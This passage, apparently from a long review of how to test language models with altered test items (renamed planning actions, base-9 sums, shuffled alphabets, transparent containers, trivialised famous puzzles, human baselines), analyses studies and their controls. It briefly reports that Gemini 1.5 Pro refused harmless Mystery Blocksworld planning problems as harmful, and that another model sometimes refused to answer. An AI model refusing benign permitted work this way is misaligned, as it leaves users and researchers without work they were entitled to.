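| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |

The other five models scored below 24% throughout, too low to be informative. For the two in the table, uninformative names made almost no difference, while misleading ones lowered scores by 11 or 12 points. The students' scores fell by only about 2 points. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 20 programs, but uninformative names seem to come close to preserving difficulty here, while misleading ones seem to increase it, at least for models.

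*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) mentions earlier work in which misleading names harmed older code models' performance more than random strings did. In its own case study, Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed obfuscated code. These names are a nuisance for anyone reading the code, but a model can copy a bad name and still work out what the code does.

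### Mystery Blocksworld

The best-known renaming test comes from planning. In Blocksworld, a hand moves one block at a time to build the required stacks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules and solutions but uses unrelated names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks in both versions. Without a worked example, the share of problems solved fell from 62.6% in Blocksworld to 0.8% in Mystery Blocksworld for Llama 3.1 405B, and from 59.3% to zero for Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview fell from 97.8% to 52.8%.

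A conventional planning program, Fast Downward, solved every problem in both versions in the same average time. This confirms that the structure is identical, but the program never uses the meaning of a name. Ordinary names help a solver that does, since everyone knows that a block with another on top of it is hard to pick up. In the mystery version, the solver has to look up each rule and ignore what "attack" usually means. The monster puzzles showed how much such a disguise can slow people down. These results include no human scores, so they don't show how much harder Mystery Blocksworld is for a competent human planner.

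As a control, Valmeekam and colleagues included in the prompt a translation of the renamed terms back into ordinary Blocksworld, and GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems. Not knowing what the words stood for therefore can't be the main reason it failed. But the model still had to apply the translation throughout the problem, which is an extra task. Asking it to translate the problem first, checking the translation, and then asking for a plan would separate translation errors from planning errors.

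Three other details affect how to read the scores:

- With random strings in place of the misleading words, o1-preview fell further, to 37.3%. But the researchers had also switched from English to a formal planning language, so the strings may not be the cause.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro refused the mystery problems because it judged that answering would be harmful. The researchers left its result out. A program that scored refusals as errors would have reported that it could not plan.
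- o1-preview did not always follow the required answer format, so a second model, GPT-4o mini, converted its plans before scoring. Earlier models had to produce the format themselves, which may have cost them some correct plans.

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found the same pattern for o1 in Logistics, a planning task about deliveries.

Reasoning models have improved greatly since then. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses 360 new problems in eight planning domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and a second version of each problem with every name replaced by a random string. The paper's current text includes Gemini 3.1 Pro.

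| Model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 |

The best conventional planner solved 234 problems in each version. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched it when names were replaced with random strings, which refutes the general claim that language models can plan only by matching familiar words. Gemini's drop between versions is small enough that chance may account for some of it. On one of the eight domains, it solved four more problems with random strings than with ordinary names.

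The model's chain of thought showed that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure, so it may have recalled something about them from training. But there is no sign that recognition helped its score, since it lost seven problems in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognised.

Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the random strings, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Corrêa and colleagues see this as extra effort to make up for the missing meaning. Random strings also tend to take more tokens to write than ordinary words, so part of the increase may come from writing the strings themselves. In either case, a tighter limit on output would have produced a larger drop in performance.

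Weaker models still do worse when familiar names are replaced with meaningless ones. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems in stages. Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, solved 67.5% with no names replaced, 47.5% with half replaced and 40.0% with all replaced. The problems were otherwise the same, but with only 40 of them, each score is uncertain by about 15 points either way. Debnath and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of meaning, and report that it came from more actions that were malformed or not allowed at that point. An action that isn't allowed is a planning error, but a malformed one may be a mistake in copying a meaningless name. Counting the two separately would show how much of the 27.5-point drop comes from planning errors.

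### Separating the format from the ability

Testers can reduce these problems before the main test, for example by matching source items and variants for token count, as Singh and Strouse did. In a renaming test, that means choosing new names that take as many tokens as the old ones. Testers have to count with the tokeniser of each model tested, because a name that is one token for one model may be four for another.

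A control item can test the format alone. Before asking for a sum, the tester can ask the model to copy the two numbers. Before asking for a plan with new names, the tester can ask which actions the rules allow in the starting position. A model that fails these questions has not shown that it can't add or plan. (An invented alphabet needs more than this, because it changes the rules along with the symbols.)

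Rim, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial-IQ*, turned this idea into a rule. Their benchmark shows pictures of stacked objects and asks how many there are, including hidden ones that must be holding others up. They first tried every prompt on trivially easy scenes: a single object, two stacked objects and a cube of eight. They treated any imperfect score on these scenes as a defect in the prompt, not a failure of the model. The leading text models all passed, as did the human annotators, who saw the same scenes.

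On the real scenes, people counted correctly 82.1% of the time, and the best model, Qwen3.5-27B, did so 17.7% of the time. The easy scenes used the same question and answer format, and the results on them make it hard to blame this gap on the instructions. With only four to eight objects, the models together were right 31.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% for people.

If a weak model really cannot count two boxes, this check would wrongly attribute the failure to the prompt. The check also missed a mistake in the multiple-choice version of a task about rotated views. The opening instructions said that the options coloured the second view, when they coloured the first, and the prompt went to the models uncorrected. Easy cases can show that a prompt is usable, but somebody still has to read it to catch mistakes like this.

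Rim and colleagues also varied the answer format. With five numbers to choose from, every model scored about 20% on counting, which is chance, while people scored 86.2%. With three, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 49%, where chance is 33%. The models' scores depend on the format, but no format brought them close to the human score.

Using several formats is a sensible precaution for text as well. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over plausible formats instead of one score. In a metamorphic test, each format should appear with both the source items and the variants, so that the tester can calculate the drop within each format. A tester who wants to report the best format should choose it on one set of questions and measure it on another, because the highest of several scores will be partly due to luck.

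If a test is not meant to measure arithmetic, it can let the model write a program for a computer to run. When Długosz and colleagues re-ran *GSM-Symbolic*, letting Phi-2 do this eliminated its performance drop. Running code would invalidate a test of addition, just as calling the planner Fast Downward would invalidate a test of the model's own planning.

Testers should check answer extraction on both versions, because a new format can change how many replies the program fails to read. Suppose a model solves 90% of the questions in either version, but the program misses 2% of its correct answers to the source items and 12% of those to the variants. The scores will be 88.2% and 79.2%, a drop of 9 points with no change in ability. Testers should count unreadable replies, refusals, copied placeholders and replies cut off by the output limit separately from wrong answers, and read a sample of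 each. If a second model tidies up the answers, as in the o1 experiment, its output needs the same checks, since it might correct a faulty plan without testers noticing.

### When the format is part of the claim

One reasonable objection to separating the two kinds of failure is that both affect users. People who use AI systems type long numbers without commas, misspell words and inherit code with bad names. If a model's accuracy falls by 20 points for such a reason, they get wrong answers, even if the model could have done the same task written another way. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) describes prompt design as part of the evaluation and not a neutral wrapper. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) likewise treats sensitivity to superficial formatting as a threat to the robustness of benchmarks.

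The objection is right about claims of reliability. For anyone who plans to paste in raw numbers, GPT-3.5's 75.6% accuracy without commas is the relevant figure, and correcting for tokens would hide the risk. But the claim that the model cannot add should be judged by the 97.8%, because consistent success in one fair format is enough to refute it. Similarly, GPT-5 solved 53 fewer planning problems without meaningful names, which is good evidence that it depends on them, but the 152 it still solved are evidence against the claim that it cannot plan.

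A weakness also matters more in use when the format that triggers it is common. Numbers without commas are very common, and code with misleading names is common enough to worry about. Users' prompts are not split into random pieces as they are in *Broken Tokens?*, so the performance drops in that paper help explain other results but do not predict what users will experience.

A model can score steadily across formats without understanding the instructions, because a model that ignores them will pass any test that only rewords them. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* cites a 2022 study by Webson and Pavlick in which models kept performing well even when the instructions were nonsense.

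## When does a changed rule or setting demand extra skills?

Counterfactual tasks change a rule or fact that people normally take for granted, whereas typing errors, new layouts and new names leave a problem's rules alone. Examples include doing sums in base 9 instead of base 10, or using an alphabet in a new order. The metamorphic relation is that a solver with a general ability should do about as well under the new assumption as under the usual one. This relation holds only if the new assumption adds no extra steps, and new assumptions often add some.

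### Eleven tasks with a changed assumption

The best-known tasks of this kind come from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), in which Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed one assumption in each of eleven tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all long outdated. They expected a model that had learned a general procedure to do about equally well on both versions of a task, and a model that had learned only the usual case to do worse on the altered version.

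A model might also do worse because it overlooked the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a comprehension check for each task, an easier question whose answer depends on the change. One task used an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. The check was to find item 4 of "qrstu", which is "u" in ordinary Python and "t" in the invented version. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on six of the tasks when it used a chain of thought.

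| Task | Changed assumption | Usual version (%) | Altered version (%) | Check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists start at 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
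| The card game SET | One of the four matching rules is inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Naming a note in a famous tune | Unusual key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that models have some general skill but also rely on narrow procedures that do not transfer. Whether a given row supports this conclusion depends on what the solver must do in the altered version.

The chess result supports them well. In both versions, the solver has to follow four moves from a starting position and check whether each is legal, so the steps are nominally the same. Half of the openings were legal only in ordinary chess and half only after the swap, so a model that ignored the swap would have got nearly every altered question wrong. GPT-4 scored 53.6%, which looks more like guessing. It could say where the pieces started but apparently could not work out which moves were legal from there.

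The tunes are a weaker case. A solver who knows "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in C major can find a note in another key by recalling it in C and then shifting it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that needing the extra step may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key. That is a fair point about how the model stored the tune, but they also note that musicians often use the same two steps, so a lower score in another key is poor evidence that the model lacks a musical ability.

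### Why 27 + 62 = 100 in base 9

Base 9 has no digit for nine, so a column that reaches nine must carry. The table compares the same written sum in both bases.

| Step | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the right-hand digits | 7 + 2 is nine | 7 + 2 is nine |
| Compare with the highest digit | Nine fits, so write 9 | Nine is too big, so write 0 and carry 1 |
| Add the left-hand digits | 2 + 6 is eight | 2 + 6 + 1 is nine |
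| Compare again | Eight fits, so write 8 | Nine is too big, so write 0 and carry 1 |
| Write any remaining carry | None | 1 |
| Answer | 89 | 100 |

The answer is right, because 27 in base 9 is 25 in base 10, 62 is 56, and their sum, 81, is written 100 in base 9. A solver could also convert both numbers to base 10, add them and convert the result back, but this takes three conversions that a base-10 problem does not need.

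The choice of sums made the base-9 and base-10 versions less alike. Wu and colleagues kept only base-9 sums whose written answer differs from the base-10 answer, because the others could not show which base the model had used. The answers differ only if some column reaches nine, so every base-9 sum requires a carry. If the base-10 numbers were drawn evenly from 10 to 99, about a quarter of the base-10 sums require no carry. The extra carrying can't explain much of GPT-4's result, though, because the model's difficulty was with carrying at nine. Without a chain of thought, it solved all 1,000 base-10 sums, including those with carries, but only 23.4% of the base-9 sums.

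The check for base-9 addition asked which number comes next. Half of its 200 questions used numbers ending in the highest digit, such as 18, which is followed by 20 in base 9. The other half used numbers ending in 0, where the base makes no difference, so a model that ignored the base would score 50%. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 scored 53.5%, so they may have failed at base-9 addition only because they kept using base 10.

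GPT-4 did better, at 90%, but still made errors. If all these errors were on numbers ending in 8, it carried correctly in only 80% of the cases that required a carry. At that rate, two carries in a row would both succeed 64% of the time. This is still far above its score on the sums, so trouble with the carry rule leaves most of the drop unexplained. However, the check only adds one, so it does not test sums such as 7 + 5, which is 13 in base 9. A model that had memorised the base-10 addition table would have to work these out afresh.

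Base 8 is a better control than the check. Its sums require the same procedure as base 9 sums, and the researchers selected them in the same way, yet GPT-4 solved 82.3% of them without a chain of thought. Extra steps therefore cannot explain the 59-point difference between the two bases. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since base 8 is common in computing and base 9 is not. This comparison supports their view better than the one with base 10.

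They also tested GPT-4 with 16 worked examples and a chain of thought, which raised its accuracy in base 9 to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. They emphasise that a gap remained. For a claim about ability, it matters more that most of the gap closed, because a model that can add in base 9 after seeing examples did not lack the ability to add.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

A dispute over letter puzzles shows how hard it can be to agree on what counts as an added step. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised these puzzles to study how people make analogies. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023, the psychologists Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on such puzzles, and concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

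Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar puzzles in its training data. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, adapted the puzzles to a reordered alphabet. They also tested people, mainly to confirm that the new problems were valid. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replaced the letters with symbols in a fixed order, and printed the new alphabet above each problem. They recruited 263 people online and gave each of them 14 problems to solve.

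On the simplest problems, people were right 75.4% of the time across all the alphabets, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3 and 45.2% for GPT-4. People's accuracy stayed about the same however unusual the alphabet was, while the models' accuracy fell sharply, especially with symbols. This pattern was much weaker on harder problems. With one added complication, such as a reversed string, people averaged 35.8% and GPT-4 27.1%, and people also did noticeably worse with symbols. The human data therefore support the relation for simple problems but not in general.

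Lewis and Mitchell also checked comprehension by asking which letter came just after or just before a given one in the new alphabet. Where the shuffle had affected the answer, GPT-4 was right 100% of the time for the next letter and 97% for the previous one. GPT-3 was right 82% of the time for the next letter, so its analogy results are harder to interpret.

### Does the puzzle require counting?

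Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, a reply published in a journal in 2025, that the shuffled version tests something besides analogy. The solver has to convert letters into positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. One of their problems uses an alphabet that includes the stretch k w b f z t and, later, q a h v g m. The solver is shown q a h v changing to q a h m and has to change k w b f in the same way. In this alphabet, m is two places after v, and t is two places after f, so the answer is k w b t. In the ordinary alphabet, the matching change would be a b c d to a b c f, and the solver would already know the order of the letters.

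| Step | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet | Possible control item |
|---|---|---|---|
| See which letter changed | The last one | The last one | none needed |
| Work out how it changed | d to f, from memory | Find v and m in the list and compare their places | How many places after v is m? |
| Make the same change | l to n, from memory | Find f in the list and move two places on | Which letter is two places after f? |

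To test their explanation, Webb and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code mainly to look up letters' positions in the list. It did about as well as the 196 people they recruited, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. Their error counts imply that the version with code solved 40 of 60 problems in which letters moved one place, and 30 of 60 in which they moved two. The result was nearly the same with a newly shuffled alphabet, so the model probably hadn't seen the problems before.

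This is good evidence that the earlier failures did not establish a general inability to make analogies. It is weaker evidence that counting caused those failures, because the two conditions differed in more than the ability to run code. The prompt told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it had no code, whereas the version with code could reason in writing first and usually did. The researchers also re-ran the problem whenever the version with code refused to answer. Testing a version that could reason in writing but not run code would have separated the effect of code from the effect of written reasoning.

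Lewis and Mitchell reply that solvers do not have to count. They argue that solvers need to know only what "next" and "previous" mean in the alphabet provided, not that b is the 6th letter of the shuffled alphabet and p the 21st. They add that Hofstadter's puzzles were never supposed to involve arithmetic with letters. Their argument is convincing for problems where letters move one place, since GPT-4 could name the next letter almost perfectly and still failed many of the analogies. It is less convincing for problems where letters move two places, which were also harder for people and which the "next letter" check doesn't cover.

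Using code may have done more than help GPT-4 count. It may also have made the problems more familiar. In one problem that Lewis and Mitchell describe, b f z t becomes b f z n, and the solver has to change p d i c in the same way. When each letter is replaced by its position in the problem's alphabet, 6 7 8 9 becomes 6 7 8 10, and the solver has to change 21 22 23 24. The program has turned an unfamiliar sequence into consecutive numbers. GPT-4's success on the converted problem shows that it can find the pattern there, but Lewis and Mitchell's objection was that GPT-4 depends on familiar material, so both sides can accept the result. Consistent with this, GPT-4 with code did very well at finding the next letter but failed all 20 problems that asked it to repair a sequence with one wrong letter, where positions help less.

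Some of those failures may not be errors. Suppose x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The expected rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. On the next string, h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues found that 46% of the errors GPT-4 made with code followed an alternative rule of this kind, similar to the 39% they cite for people. The researchers marked as correct the answer they considered most abstract, and a solver can reasonably prefer another.

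*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, suggests that the models' trouble with new alphabets could come from retrieving knowledge, abstracting the pattern or re-representing the problem. Accuracy on the finished puzzle cannot show which of these is responsible. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) sensibly uses only the simplest changes, such as moving one or two letters along, and compares the Latin alphabet with Greek and with invented symbols. Its 42 child participants were expected to know all the rules, so the new alphabets were the main possible source of difficulty for them.

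Another of Lewis and Mitchell's variants is harder to dismiss. They took three-by-three grids in which the solver fills in a missing number, and moved the gap from the last cell to a random one. People scored 71.5% on the original grids and 77.1% on the variants, while GPT-4 fell from 81.0% to 47.7%. GPT-4 had correctly located the gap in all nine positions of a simple grid, and replacing the digits with symbols barely affected its score, so neither difficulty reading the grid nor unfamiliar symbols can explain the drop. But the last cell is the most natural one for a system that continues text to fill, which may explain it. Asking the model to write out the whole grid with the gap filled would test this explanation.

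### The transparent container

The next dispute concerns theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know, believe and want. In a common test for children, a container's label does not match its contents, and the child has to predict what someone who has not looked inside will believe. In one version written for language models, a container of ice cream is labeled "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container before, reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The answer is jam, since Anna knows only what the label says. An earlier study found that GPT-4 solved 90% of such stories.

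In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman slightly altered these stories. In one version, the container is transparent, so Anna can see the ice cream and the answer changes. GPT-3.5 still assigned a 95% probability to the word on the label. Many concluded from his results that models had learned the usual story and not how beliefs work.

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) looked for the step at which the models went wrong. Its method, SCALPEL, spells out one unstated inference at a time and tests whether the models still fail. The study used 14 stories with transparent containers and ran each version 20 times.

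| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond "transparent" | 22.1 | 20.4 |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 18.9 | 20.4 |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| She also recognises what the label says | not tested | 27.1 |
| She also visualises what is inside | not tested | 55.7 |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54.3 | 89.6 |

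Guessing between the two foods would give 50%, so both models clearly favoured the label at first. Explaining "transparent" did not help, which suggests the word was not the problem. Saying Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, and saying she recognised the contents nearly solved the problem for GPT-4. The sentence about the label is almost identical to the one about the contents, so the extra length does not explain the gain. Saying she visualised the contents helped less, so mentioning her thoughts explains only part of the gain.

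GPT-4 therefore failed mainly because it did not infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will know what is in it. Whether that inference is an extra demand depends on what the test is supposed to measure. If it is meant to measure how well a model predicts people's actions from their beliefs, then working out what Anna can see is a separate step, and GPT-4 did well once the story supplied that step. But Pi and colleagues consider inferring knowledge from sight an important part of theory of mind, which seems right. They conclude that the models do more than match patterns but are less robust than people.

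The 89.6% is not a theory-of-mind score, because the story already states that Anna recognises the ice cream, which leaves hardly any belief to infer. The study also lacks a check that adds the same sentence about looking at the container to the opaque-container story, where the answer should still be "jam". A model that switched to "ice cream" there would only be responding to the mention of looking.

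The variant also has problems that are not specific to models. Anna reads the label and is delighted, so a reader may assume that the label pleased her, much as the kiwi problem may lead a reader to subtract. Pi and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which people also did relatively poorly on the transparent version. If that finding is right, a model's failure on this version is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability people have.

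### Famous puzzles made trivial

If a variant takes fewer steps than the original, extra demands cannot explain a model's failure on it. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) removed the difficulty from 97 well-known puzzles with small edits. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can't all end up the same colour, but proving it takes some mathematics. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all 47 end up maroon.

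All ten models tested did worse on the easy versions. To find out whether the resemblance to a famous puzzle caused this, the researchers also rewrote 64 of the easy versions in a new setting with the same logic, for example replacing chameleons with football fans.

| Model | 97 originals (%) | 97 easy versions (%) | 64 easy versions (%) | The same 64 in a new setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |
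| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |

The models did better in the new setting, and Malek and colleagues take this as evidence that they had memorised the originals. It probably is, but the way the questions were chosen exaggerates the effect. The instructions for writing the easy versions said to keep editing until large models gave the old solution or answer. For the new settings, the researchers started again if the model that wrote a version could not solve it. Because models do not answer consistently, selecting one set for failure and the other for success would produce some gap even if the setting made no difference. For o3 the gap is only 5 points, or about three questions.

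The models' written solutions are better evidence than the scores. Four annotators found material from the original puzzle in o1's solutions to 38 of the 97 easy versions, and in 22 of these the solution was almost identical to the original one and the answer was wrong. One puzzle describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and a feminist. The first is more likely, because adding a condition cannot raise a probability. The easy version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. o1 called this "the well-known 'Linda problem'", explained the rule about added conditions and wrongly chose the bank teller.

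o1's mistake may be one of attention rather than reasoning, because its explanation correctly answers the familiar puzzle instead of the one it was given. A person who skims a familiar puzzle can do the same, or may take the change for a misprint. But inattention does not explain every case. Gemini 1.5 Pro's solution to the chameleon puzzle begins by correctly listing 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon, so it did not overlook the changed number. It then applies the method for the hard version without checking whether the problem still requires it, miscalculates the remainder when 47 is divided by 3, and concludes that the chameleons cannot all match. With the correct remainder, 2, the same argument would have allowed them all to turn maroon.

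To separate these cases, the tester can add a control item that asks the model, before it solves the problem, how many purple chameleons there are or how the question differs from the well-known version. A model that reports the change and still gives the old answer has not simply misread the text. It also helps to know how well people do on the easy version. Malek and colleagues regard the answers as obvious but report no human results. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, a 2024 study of seven models, used simplified versions of classic reasoning problems that other researchers had already tried on people.

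The models in these disputes are no longer current, so the results should not be taken to describe those of 2026. More recent, indirect evidence suggests that the best models now handle unfamiliar conditions much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse when planning problems used meaningless names, and the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* rarely missed an elementary question on a single try. Neither result shows how often these models would still give the original answer to a famous puzzle that has been made trivial.

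### A control for every added step

These cases suggest a way to design such tests:

1. Write down the steps that a solver needs for the source item and for the variant. If there are several reasonable methods, do this for each.
2. Mark every step that occurs only in the variant, or that the solver could do from memory in the source item but must work out in the variant.
3. Decide which of the marked steps belong to the ability being tested. The others are extra demands.
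4. Write a control item for each extra demand, and give it to the model under the same conditions as the variant.
5. Interpret the drop as evidence about the ability only if the model passes the controls.

The marked steps in base 9 addition are adding two digits, recognising when the total is too large for one digit, and carrying. The controls would be single-digit sums such as 7 + 5, with and without a carry from the previous column. The controls for the transparent container would include asking directly whether Anna knows what is inside.

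A pass mark is hard to set because small errors accumulate. If a model solves a share *A* of the source items, and carries out the added steps correctly with probabilities c₁, c₂ and so on, its expected accuracy on the variants is roughly

A × c₁ × c₂ × …

If errors are independent, a model that solves 95% of the source items and gets each of three added steps right 97% of the time should solve about 87% of the variants. The added steps would explain a drop of about 8 points, and only a larger drop would need another explanation. Even a larger drop may come from the difficulty of doing all the steps together, which controls that test each step separately do not measure.

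The controls can be faulty. The check for the invented Python required the model to run a line of code, so a model that was bad at running code would fail it even if it had understood the new rule. The base-9 check had the opposite problem, because a model could get half of it right without noticing the base. A model can also know a fact and not use it. If asked, GPT-4 might well have said that people can see into transparent containers, and still have ignored this in the story.

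For that reason, testers should also supply the result of an added step, as Pi and colleagues did, and check whether the failure remains. In the letter puzzles, they could print a number under each letter of the shuffled alphabet, so the model would have every position without running code or writing out its reasoning. If it solved the puzzles with the numbers but not without them, locating the letters was the obstacle. If it still failed, that would be evidence against Webb and colleagues' explanation.

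## How do people do on both versions?

Control items test only the extra demands that a tester has thought of. People who try both versions of a question may run into others. Testers also need human scores on both versions to interpret a model's drop. Suppose that a model falls from 90% on the source items to 70% on the variants, and that people score 90% on the source items. If people score 89% on the variants, the model has a weakness that they don't share, but if they score 70%, the change either made the questions harder for everyone or made the answer key wrong. Testers can't distinguish these cases from the human score on the source items alone.

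Benchmarks often publish a human score for only one version of their questions. In *AffToM* (2026), a test of how well models follow people's emotions in videos, five graduate students answered 88.8% of 250 questions correctly. That score doesn't show how they would have done on altered versions. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026) has a more useful design because it tested both people and models on linguistic puzzles in an original format and a generated one.

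Without human results on the variants, testers have to assume how people would do on them. Several researchers have checked such assumptions and found that people often behaved differently than others had expected.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

In Webson and Pavlick's 2022 study, models judged whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference). The models did about as well with senseless instructions as with sensible ones. The researchers assumed that people would do much worse if the instruction was irrelevant or asked for something else, so they doubted that models use instructions as people do.

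Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption on people in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* A sensible instruction asked, for instance, whether the reader would be justified in saying the second sentence. An irrelevant one was a remark that single-family zoning is bad for American cities. A misleading one asked for a different task, such as judging whether the paragraph was a positive review. For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose sentences on which the two tasks had opposite answers, so anyone who followed the instruction would score close to zero on inference. The table gives the median inference accuracy for each kind of instruction.

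| Instruction | People (%) | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-3.5 (%) | T0++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 78.1 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Misleading | 26.8 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Irrelevant | 75.9 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| None | 73.0 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 79.2 |

People followed the misleading instructions, as expected, and GPT-4 was the only one of these models that did much the same. But irrelevant instructions lowered people's scores by only about 2 points, presumably because they guessed what the researchers wanted. The earlier study had counted the same behaviour against the models, assuming that people's scores would drop more. GPT-4's score dropped 21 points with irrelevant instructions, so by that standard it would have seemed more human-like than the people did.

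The misleading condition used different sentences from the others, and people may find it unusually easy to guess that the task is inference, as Webson and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the assumption that people need a relevant instruction to do this task does not hold.

### Practice for people but not for models

The second case concerns grammar. In "The keys that the man beside the cabinets holds are old", the verb "are" must agree with "keys", not the nearer "man", and "holds" must agree with "man", not the nearer "cabinets". Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult nested sentences of this sort better than language models.

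Andrew Lampinen, who compares human and machine cognition, noticed that the people and the models had taken different tests. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* reports that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the sentences with no examples. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. They also handled sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people, so there is no human result to compare for those sentences.

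The original gap combined a difference in grammar with a difference in preparation. This holds even if examples teach the model the task instead of revealing an ability it already had, since training people can do the same. Webson and colleagues add that there is reason to expect a bare question to lower models' scores more than people's, because a model trained to continue all kinds of text may not continue the question with an exam answer. They agree with Lampinen that tests with examples are probably the more productive way to measure competence, even though the choice of examples then affects the result.

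### Reading once or looking back

The third case shows how much a human score can depend on the way people read the questions. In 2024, Dentella and colleagues reported that people answered 90% of a set of short comprehension questions correctly and that language models did worse. One item says that Flavia and Jack avoided Mary and that Lucy and Flavia avoided Franck. It then asks whether Franck avoided anyone, and the expected answer is no.

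Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, gave the same items to 120 people recruited online. Half saw the statement and question together and scored 85.2%. The other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared and scored 73.0%. An earlier version of the paper, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), reports scores of 81% for GPT-4 and 76% for Falcon-180B-Chat. Both models scored between the two groups of people. The newer reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 answered everything correctly.

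Rakshit and colleagues prefer the comparison in which people could not reread, because people normally hear or read a sentence once. That is reasonable for claims about everyday comprehension. Allowing rereading seems fairer for claims about what a model can do, since, as they point out, a model can refer back to the whole text while it answers. When rereading was allowed, people did beat the older models, so the finding that human comprehension had been overestimated depends largely on which condition is used.

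Some of the remaining gap between 85.2% and 90% is unexplained. Rakshit and colleagues note that the earlier study's human score included catch trials, which are very easy questions that check whether people are paying attention. These made up 5% of the trials. Even if people got all of them right, including them would raise 85.2% only to 85.9%.

The evidence that the earlier study underrated the models is stronger. Rakshit and colleagues asked a new group of people to re-mark 840 of the models' longer written answers from that study. They counted an original mark as an error only if at least 80% of the new markers agreed. By that rule, 191 answers marked wrong were right and 54 marked right were wrong. Correcting these errors would raise the models' overall accuracy by about 16 points.

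Human errors also exposed doubtful questions. Four in ten items asked about actions that people usually return, such as kissing or hugging. If Mary kissed Alice, a reader may suppose that Alice kissed Mary back, but under the answer key that is wrong. People made more errors on these items than on the rest, and so did the weaker models. Similarly, linguists regard "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" as grammatical, but people gave it an average of 1.44 on a scale where 7 is fully grammatical. A tester who relied on the textbook answer would have wrongly assumed that people judge the sentence grammatical.

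### The stew on the table

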